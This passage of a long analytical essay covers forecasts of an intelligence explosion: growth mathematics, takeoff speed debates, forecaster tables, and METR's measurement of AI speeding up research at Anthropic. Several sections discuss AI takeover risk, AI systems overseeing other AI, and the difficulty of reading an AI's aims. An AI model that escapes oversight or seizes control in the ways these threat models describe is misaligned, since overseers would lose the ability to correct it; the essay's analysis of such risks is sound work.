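More recent predictions of a stall have done badly. Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. In late 2024, news reports described disappointing results from larger models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the most prominent believers in scaling, told Reuters that the age of scaling had given way to one of "wonder and discovery". *Is AI progress slowing down?* describes a new consensus that making models bigger was finished and would be replaced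 by letting them think for longer, and says it was too early to rule out gains from bigger models.

Time horizons kept rising steeply through 2025 and into 2026. The reports were partly right, since much of the rise came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. But pretraining also improved. In *AI #196*, thezvi notes that OpenAI released figures in November 2026 on how the *perplexity* of its pretraining had improved. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

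This record is good evidence that trouble with one method doesn't mean a general stall, because researchers and money moved to another. It is much weaker evidence that another method will always be available. Reinforcement learning could grow so quickly because it started as a tiny share of total compute, and a company can't repeat that growth once reinforcement learning takes up half the budget. A few years of failed predictions are also a small sample to weigh against two real slumps.

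### Physical limits

Physical limits have already slowed one kind of progress in computing. Chip clock speeds stopped rising quickly around 2005 because faster chips got too hot. Manufacturers put more processors on each chip instead, and today's AI runs on chips that do thousands of calculations at once.

Other limits are much further away. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. Even if every operation has to erase a thousand bits, that is over 200,000 times the minimum. Ordinary silicon transistors will probably stop getting more efficient long before they reach that minimum, so using most of this margin would take new kinds of hardware. As for energy supply, the sunlight that reaches the Earth carries almost 10,000 times as much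 power as humanity uses.

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber told Schlak that the only limits on self-improving AI are the speed of light and the available computing power. Light travels 10 centimetres during one cycle of a 3-gigahertz clock, so signals take more cycles to cross a larger machine. This delay limits how fast a huge machine can work on a problem whose steps depend on one another, but it hardly affects millions of copies of an AI working separately.

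The corresponding limit for software is the least computation that a given level of intelligence needs, and nobody knows what it is. But the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence can't need more power than that, and the systems of 2026 are still far from any limit set by physics.

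## How fast an intelligence explosion could go, and whether it can be predicted

Physical limits allow AI systems far more capable than today's, but they don't determine how quickly a self-improvement loop could approach those limits. People often call fast progress "exponential" and very fast progress "vertical", but these are different kinds of growth. An AI system could improve alarmingly fast without its growth ever becoming vertical.

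### Three kinds of growth

In exponential growth, a quantity rises by the same percentage in every period. If AI ability grew 10% a month, it would be about three times as high after a year.

In faster-than-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Suppose ability grows 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on. After a year it is about 310 times as high, but it will still be finite on any future date.

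Ord calls growth *singular* if it reaches infinity in a finite time, at a point mathematicians call a singularity. An example is 4/(4 − *t*), where *t* is time in years. It starts at 1, reaches 2 after two years and 4 after three, and passes every finite number before the end of the fourth year.

The growth equation that economists use for research does not distinguish between the last two kinds. Growth in that equation is always singular when AI does all the research and returns are high enough for progress to speed up. Ord shows that the equation makes singular growth look much easier to reach than it is, because it treats the feedback as instantaneous.

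### Generation time

The *generation time*, or how long one round of the self-improvement loop takes, depends heavily on what the AI is improving. In Ord's examples, developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, improving pretraining takes months, and changing the software around a model takes seconds.

Suppose each round of improvement takes one year and squares the ability score. Starting at 2, the score goes to 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and then about 4.3 billion after five years. This growth is very fast, but the score is still finite at any date, because only a finite number of rounds can have finished by then and each adds a finite amount. The same is true for any finite improvement per round and any minimum round length, however short.

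Reaching infinity by some date requires infinitely many rounds before it, so the rounds must shrink towards zero, and do so fast enough. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only about 12,000 fit into ten years. If the first takes 1 year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years.

Ord turns this into a theorem. If *T*ₙ is the length of round *n* and Δ*A*ₙ is the improvement it brings, growth is singular exactly when

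Σ*T*ₙ is finite and Σ Δ*A*ₙ is infinite

If a loop fails one condition, greatly exceeding the other doesn't make up for it. The improvements don't have to get bigger. If each round takes half as long as the last, adding a single point per round is enough for an intelligence explosion.

Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. In the squaring example, the fourth round contains eight doublings and the fifth contains sixteen, so the doubling time falls from about six weeks to about three. It keeps falling towards zero, although the rounds don't get shorter. Anyone who tracked only the doubling time could wrongly conclude that the score would reach infinity in a finite time.

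### Solomonoff's example, with a floor

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple loop of this kind. Human engineers were doubling the speed of computers about every two years. If AI took over all their work, and worked twice as fast when its computers were twice as fast, the first doubling would take two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, so speed would become infinite at the end of year four.

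Suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, a figure chosen only for illustration. The first four doublings finish as before, after 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 years. The fifth would have taken about six weeks, but instead takes three months and finishes at the end of year four, when speed is 32 times its starting value. Every later doubling also takes three months, so speed grows 16-fold a year and there is no singularity. Speed reaches 512 times its starting value after five years and 8,192 times after six.

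Even the capped version is generous, because it assumes that engineers need only faster computers. Real chip progress has also required more and more researchers and money, and factories that take years to build.

Ord thinks a minimum generation time is particularly likely. He finds it plausible that an explosion would start with exponential growth at the pace of human researchers, speed up while AI shortened the improvement cycle, and then settle into much faster exponential growth at machine speed. Growth would level off later, as ability approached some ceiling.

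### Too fast for institutions

Growth can be dangerous without being singular, or even faster than exponential. Ord points out that if AI sped up progress tenfold, people would have to cope with a decade of advances every year. Governments rarely work at that speed. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. In the capped example, once speed was doubling every three months, it would rise about 10,000-fold over the same length of time.

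Institutions were already struggling to keep up with ordinary AI progress in 2025. The International AI Safety Report, backed by thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, first came out in January 2025. Nine months later, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) explained the decision to publish an early update. In those months, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, had risen from about 5% to about 25%.

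Chan and colleagues share this worry, though their paper describes an intelligence explosion as far from certain. They warn that once one begins, "the window for action may close" (quoted in Olson, 2026, *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*).

The effects on most people's jobs could take much longer to arrive. In *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates the delay between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance of a delay under three years and a 50% chance of one under ten. A slow spread would give workers time to adjust, but it wouldn't help much against a danger that starts inside an AI company, as the attack on Hugging Face did.

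### Sudden or gradual takeoff

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky has long argued that takeoff could be sudden, with AI having little visible effect on the world beforehand. The best-known case for a gradual takeoff comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent the method of training models on human ratings and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

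In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano proposed a testable definition of slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. World output has recently grown about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. To double in four, it would have to grow 19% a year. Christiano's "slow" takeoff is still very fast by ordinary standards, but people would see a few years of obvious upheaval before the most extreme changes.

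His main argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is nearly as useful. Because many companies are looking for improvements, a single missing piece is unlikely to separate a system of little value from one that can outdo everybody. The history of technology mostly fits this, since crude versions usually come first.

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence comes from evolution. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same structure, but only humans build rockets. He concludes that a modest change in design can enormously increase what a mind can do. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so it left easy gains unused. AI developers are always looking for useful abilities, so they should find the easy gains early. That's a good reply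 if developers can recognise the gains, but it doesn't rule out a discovery that makes many abilities possible at once.

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for something to bet on in a debate that began in late 2021. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This favours Yudkowsky only slightly, because both had thought it unlikely.

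Later evidence is mixed. The Epoch index has risen fairly steadily since 2024, and coding agents became popular well before AI could do research alone, as one would expect in a gradual takeoff. Progress in mathematics has been more abrupt. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's claim that AI brought more advances in mathematics in October 2026 than there had been in the previous decade. He asked what would happen if machine learning advanced as abruptly, though he admitted that it is messier and depends more on compute.

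Christiano's forecasts have also become hard to reconcile with a slow takeoff. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), he now sees a reasonable chance of AI "much better than humans at almost everything" within a year. World output hasn't come close to doubling in the past four years. If such systems arrived in 2027 and doubled it the year after, takeoff would be fast by the 2018 definition. Takeoff could still be slow if the systems took many years to change the wider economy, even if a laboratory had gone through an intelligence explosion in the meantime. The definition measures how much warning economic growth would provide, which can be very different from the warning an AI company would get.

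### Small differences in the feedback

When returns to research (*r*) are close to the threshold for acceleration, a small error in measuring them changes the predicted dates by years. In the growth equation with fully automated research, λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times its initial pace after about 20 months if *r* is 1.5, 37 months if *r* is 1.2, and five and a half years if *r* is 1.1. It takes more than ten years if *r* is 1.05, and never happens if *r* is exactly 1. The published estimates of *r* are far too uncertain to distinguish between these cases.

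Forecasters who use other measures have the same difficulty. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) note in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that there is strong disagreement over whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially as the inputs to AI increase, and that the answer can lead to "vastly different predictions".

According to Ord, even perfect measurements of today's loop couldn't show whether growth would be singular, because that depends on the loop's whole future path, and strong returns later could make up for weak ones now. He would still count high returns today as some evidence for an explosion, and he recommends tracking generation times as well.

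He also warns that a singularity in a measure of AI progress doesn't necessarily mean a singularity in the world. If an AI system's METR time horizon went to infinity, the system would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's collection, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

### Abilities that arrive in jumps

Forecasters couldn't say what the next model would be able to do even if they knew exactly how much compute and research would go into it. Under LeCun's formula for accumulating errors, raising the chance of getting each step right from 90% to 99% raises the chance of finishing a 100-step job from about 0.003% to 37%, and raising it to 99.9% brings that chance to 90%. Accuracy on each step improves smoothly, but to a customer the system seems to have suddenly learned the job. Forecasters could calculate the date of that jump in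 this example, but for most real jobs nobody knows how many steps matter or which mistakes the system can repair.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* shows how wrong a careful forecaster can be. Its author expected AI systems to have a time horizon about four times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks. It turned out to be about twenty times as long, and the author thinks the ratio could be well over a hundred. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, however, the horizon is only a third to a half as long as on METR's. A single system's horizon can therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60 between kinds of work, so it is hard to tell from its average ability which jobs it can take over.

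### Predicting a better mind

Vinge argued that greater minds would make the future unpredictable, and his argument applies even if we have good data. A weak chess player who could predict every move a champion would make could play just as well by making those moves. So nobody can predict a much stronger player's moves in detail, and the same should be true of a machine that is much better than people at science or strategy.

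A weak chess player who can't predict a champion's moves can still predict with great confidence that the champion will win. Similarly, people might predict that a superintelligence would cure a disease without being able to say how. But to make such predictions, they need to know what the stronger party is trying to do. Everyone knows that a chess champion is trying to win, but developers can't simply read an AI system's aims from its code. If they are wrong about its aims, they could be wrong about the outcome as well as the method.

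According to BetaKit, Christiano expects large parts of AI development to soon become "extremely hard" for humans to follow, so people would have to rely on AI systems to review other AI systems.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts made in 2026 differ by more than twenty years, partly because the forecasters use different milestones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November. The forecast uses two milestones. A company has a *Superhuman AI Researcher* when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

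Christiano's November lectures are mainly about an *AI takeover*, in which AI systems control what happens on Earth as humans do now, and one person could no more stop them than stop the US military. Christiano thinks there is a high risk of this within three years. He puts it at roughly 50% if people build AI as quickly and easily as they can. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* quotes a forecast by his interviewer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

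The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of experts and surveys "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
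| Lifland and colleagues, November | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| thezvi, November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano, as summarised by Patel in thezvi, November | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown |
| Patel, in The Long Game | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
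| Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, June | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May | AGI | Median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, April–May | AGI | Median 2047, if it arrives before 2100 |

The widest gap in the table clearly reflects a disagreement about how AI will develop, rather than different definitions. The AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028, even though that is a higher bar than the panel's AGI. The panel answered before the autumn's news, but that doesn't fully explain the gap.

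Lifland and colleagues use several methods to predict when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive, and get dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest date comes from a detailed model, using only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. Also requiring a much smaller speed-up in May moves that date later. The mid-2028 date comes from extending a trend in how much people say AI speeds up their work. Several of the methods use the same recent evidence from one company, so their fairly close agreement is weaker support than it seems.

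Christiano acknowledges that nobody has a quantitative model or a set of similar past cases that could show whether the risk is 10% or 50%, so any figure is a subjective opinion. His coin-flip estimate reflects how worried a well-informed person is. It deserves some weight, but it shouldn't be treated as a measured frequency.

thezvi draws a sensible practical conclusion, which is that a plan is bad if it needs superintelligence to arrive after 2027, and also bad if it has no fallback in case superintelligence takes longer.

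### How earlier forecasts turned out

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both earlier and later. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI fully automating coding and AI research by 2027. At the end of September 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found the world about one month behind the scenario, though it had tested only the easiest predictions. By January 2026 the team had moved its forecast for autonomous coding to the early 2030s and for superintelligence to 2034, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), citing The Guardian.

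Forecast dates then began to move closer again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Some of the change came from new measurements, but some came from Kokotajlo's judgment. Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he cut the 80% time horizon he thought automated coding would need from three years to one.

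The group barely changed its forecasts in August. Even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. Based on METR's report, the group now believes that this happened. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had also expected a smaller speed-up, of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

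An earlier dispute about *AI 2027* shows how uncertain that quantity is. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, a critic pointed out that the team's own estimate put AI's boost to research at only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that date. The team now estimates that the boost is five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI became far more useful to researchers in a short time, or at least one of these estimates is badly wrong.

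Christiano has moved even further. In a 2023 interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he put the chance of transformative AI at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. In September 2026 he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). Two months later he called the risk of a takeover over the same period exceptionally high, even with realistic policy responses.

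Anthropic has made the bolder forecast that "powerful AI" will arrive by early 2027. Dario Amodei describes such AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make the prediction precise enough to test, and concluded that it probably wouldn't come true.

Most of the forecasts that missed in 2026 predicted too little acceleration, so short timelines should be taken seriously even though *AI 2027* once looked too early. But forecasts that moved by years after a single report, much of which Anthropic redacted, could easily move back after the next one.

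## Measurements of AI systems doing AI research

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small team from METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at one company, Anthropic. METR published its report on 5 November, and it changed many forecasts that month.

METR calls its access unprecedented. According to the passages that thezvi quotes, Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of its progress in algorithmic efficiency, and figures on staff, training compute and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models.

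### The doubling at Anthropic

METR's main number comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an outside summary of the method, describes a scale built from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for an acceleration, an analyst fits two straight lines that meet at a date *t*₀:

score = *a* + *b*₁ × *t* before *t*₀

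score = *a* + *b*₁ × *t*₀ + *b*₂ × (*t* − *t*₀) after it

The acceleration is *b*₂/*b*₁, the new slope divided by the old one. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This fits METR's overall judgment, which applies only to well-specified tasks, that the pace has roughly doubled.

Much of the case depends on models that nobody outside Anthropic can use. The Indian Express lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. thezvi points out that someone looking only at released models could reasonably see a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and no other change in pace. A trend line that Anthropic drew through eight models earlier in the year rose 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead of it, but the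 later Claude Opus 4.7 was only one point above it.

The result also depends on how one analyses the scores:

| Estimate | Anthropic's pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR, including newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
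| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |

An estimate of 1.1 would leave almost nothing to explain. Most of the estimates are well above that, so Anthropic's progress on these benchmarks likely did speed up, though it is much less clear by how much.

### Whether AI caused it

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. By that estimate, if Anthropic's pace had doubled, it would be only 1.2 times the old pace without AI. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

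After METR's report, the blogger nostalgebraist posted a rival explanation on the comment page *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such speedup in 2024 but showed a similar one in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later. If so, each company has sped up once and Anthropic has now overtaken OpenAI, rather than the industry's frontier having sped up twice.

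Epoch AI gives this some support. It found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models, although several other curves fit each measure about as well. METR's own estimate also falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, and METR concedes that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later acceleration look larger.

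OpenAI is a useful comparison because its researchers also use agents heavily. Its progress since August 2025, measured by its internal version of the index, has been only slightly faster than Epoch's trend for the whole frontier. The two versions aren't strictly comparable, but a second doubling should still be visible. If AI assistance had doubled the pace at Anthropic, OpenAI's progress would probably have sped up more than it did.

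An industry average can mislead in a similar way. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. The combined growth rate rose mostly because Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

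nostalgebraist's explanation fits the timing of the break at least as well as METR's does. It fits less well with what METR heard in interviews, where staff described dramatic help from AI. The two explanations also predict different things. A late switch to reasoning models should leave Anthropic on a new, steeper line that stays straight, as OpenAI's did. If AI assistance is the cause, the line should keep getting steeper as the assistants improve. One year of scores is too short to show which is happening.

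### What METR could not publish

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, which Anthropic heavily redacted before publication. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that revealing what drives the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is a sensible reason, but withholding the information also benefits Anthropic because its competitors would like to have it.

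Readers therefore have to trust METR more than they should have to. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access and let it use their models for free. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's staff also disagreed about the result.

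The redactions matter most for judging whether AI progress will stall, because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind METR's current view of the bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of compute, data or new algorithms would significantly hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. But it says it isn't confident in its view of the bottlenecks, which changed several times as it received more detailed information.

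METR's findings also suggest that Anthropic's earlier public statements were too cautious about acceleration. METR compared the public and private versions of the company's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling of its pace. After METR's report, Ajeya Cotra of METR said that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Some delay is hard to avoid, because a new rate of progress can't be measured until several models have come out, but a warning system that lags by months is a poor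 guide to progress that could be speeding up.

### Code and staff polls

If Anthropic's research as a whole has sped up about twofold, most of the company's larger figures must measure something other than the overall speed of research. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. A typical engineer there merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

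Kwa (2026), of METR, estimated what the eightfold increase in code could mean for research. He concludes that coding agents alone more than double what a researcher at Anthropic gets done, provided that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. To illustrate, under a common textbook assumption, if coding is a third of research, output rises by the cube root of the increase in code, so eight times as much code doubles output. If half of that code is padding, the true increase is fourfold and output rises by a factor of about 1.6. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

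Estimates from staff polls are much larger. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams was that they produced four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without AI. (The estimate that each point on the Epoch index makes research 9% more productive also starts from a fourfold gain.) By October, staff who used the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

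METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and speeding up one employee doesn't speed up the whole company equally. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since.

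Both kinds of figure include work that may do little to improve the next model. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Without Claude, nobody would have spent four years on it, so counting the fixes as four years of progress would greatly exaggerate their value.

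### Experiments and judgment

Anthropic's training-code test is a cleaner measurement because the task stays the same. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing every correctness check. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

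Claude is clearly very good at making code more efficient. But a 52-fold gain is possible only if the starting code is very inefficient. Engineers have spent years tuning the code for real training runs, so it has far less room for improvement.

A second experiment gave agents more freedom. They designed their own experiments to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored the results on a scale where 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. That was roughly ten times as many hours as the people worked, assuming ordinary working weeks, and the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

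In both tests, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule. To test judgment, Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone off course. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, decided whether the human or the model had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5 was judged to have the better idea 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64%. With 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but could be small. Because Anthropic picked moments when the human had done badly, the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers.

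*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, with no automatic score to aim for. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 pursued the research questions behind two papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not recall the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome on one of the questions.

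Two papers are a tiny sample, and researchers may be harsh judges of someone else's answer to their own question. The models have also improved since July. Still, this test comes closer than Anthropic's to what full automation would require, and the agents failed at the part of the work for which nobody could define a score in advance.

### How much of the research Claude leads

In September, Anthropic published estimates of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude models made the ratings, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates from Anthropic's automation data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

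That extrapolation is less reliable because research tasks differ. People presumably handed over the easiest quarter of the work first, and the rest may include the kind of task that Kirgis and colleagues' agents got wrong. Claude's share of the progress could also be far below its 26% share of the work if the best ideas all come from the part that people still lead.

### OpenAI's research intern

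OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's agents had needed human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

Naam uses figures like these to argue that the real tasks OpenAI's agents can complete have lengthened far more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts implied. He thinks this is because benchmarks favour clear-cut problems, and he finds the same pattern in data from Google.

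His evidence is a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job an AI can do in a company. It is weaker evidence about the rate of improvement, because researchers tend to give agents harder jobs as the agents improve. An agent can therefore get much better while its success rate on the jobs it is given hardly changes.

Naam and METR could both be right. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and METR's finding covers only Anthropic. An agent can also be useful without working alone. If a researcher spends one hour correcting an agent's work on a job that would have taken eight, the agent has saved seven hours even though it couldn't do the job alone.

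### Picking the low apples

Even a real doubling caused entirely by AI might not last. The *apple-picking* model of research explains why by comparing possible improvements to apples at different heights on a tree. People can reach quite high, but they leave many low apples because each is too small to be worth an engineer's day. Agents are cheap, so they quickly pick the low apples once they can reach them. That year's harvest is enormous, but the next one depends on how many new apples have come within reach.

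As an invented example, suppose agents can find a first 1% improvement for $100, and each further percent costs twice as much as the one before. If the company is willing to pay up to $6,400 for a percent, the agents find seven of them almost at once. If each new model then halves all the prices, it brings only one more percent within budget. Anyone who measured progress during the first burst would have badly overestimated the long-run rate.

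The long-run rate depends on how often new models arrive and how much each one lowers the cost of an improvement, compared with how quickly improvements get more expensive. If each model cut the cost to a quarter, it would add two percent instead of one. If the first burst of improvements helps the company build the next model sooner, it could start a feedback loop.

Some of Anthropic's evidence seems to reflect easy gains. The company describes staff using Claude for "long-deferred cleanup", and a backlog of that kind eventually runs out. But adding the newest unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9, which is at least a weak sign that the gains had not run out by October.

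The most useful measurement would be the cost of each further percent of improvement on a problem where people have already made most of the easy gains. The NanoGPT speedrun is a good candidate. In this public contest, people train a small language model to a fixed level of prediction error on eight Nvidia chips as fast as they can. They cut the record from 45 minutes in 2024 to under three minutes in 2025. Researchers could start an AI agent from the current record, increase its budget step by step and note what each percent costs. They could repeat this with each new AI model, starting from the latest record.

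If agents are only working through a backlog of easy improvements, the cost of each further 1% gain will rise after every record, and new models will not bring it back down. If each new model lowers that cost by at least as much as the previous gains raised it, agents can keep up the pace of improvement. Measuring the same cost for human contestants would show whether agents are cheaper only for the easy gains.

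The results of a small contest can't show what happens in a full-sized training run, where one experiment may cost millions of dollars. To find out, Anthropic would have to separate the improvements in its recent models that its staff already knew about but had never had time for from those nobody had thought of before. If most were already known, progress should slow down again as the backlog runs out. METR received data that attributed progress to specific staff, so Anthropic may already have much of the information it needs.

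## Whether people can stop AI development

If AI progress isn't going to stop by itself, somebody would have to stop it, and many people think that is impossible. Their argument usually runs like this:

1. Advanced AI promises enormous gains in money and power.
2. Rivals will not stop, so anyone who does stop loses those gains to them.
3. An agreement to stop is worthless, because nobody could check that the others were keeping it.
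4. So nobody will stop.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has stated a more careful version, the "technological completion conjecture". According to this conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology makes possible, as long as research doesn't effectively cease. It gives no dates, and because it applies only if research continues, it can't establish that a halt is impossible.

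### Do large gains make a technology inevitable?

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists technologies that she guesses were worth a lot of money but that people have held back out of caution or on ethical grounds. They include nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the bacterium killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Valuable technologies can also go undeveloped for a long time when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

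Grace's cases show that a valuable technology doesn't always arrive as fast as it could, but they are weaker evidence that people could hold back AI. She chose cases in which restraint had worked, so we can't tell from her list how often it fails. Few of the technologies on it would have given whoever developed them first a lasting lead over everyone else, and AI might. Chan and colleagues think a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one.

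Grace also argues that a machine that would kill its builder is worth nothing to the builder, so no one has an economic incentive to make it on purpose. But builders disagree about the danger. In a survey she cites, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5–10% chance that AI would destroy humanity, and someone who believes that may still think the potential benefits justify the risk.

### A game between two developers

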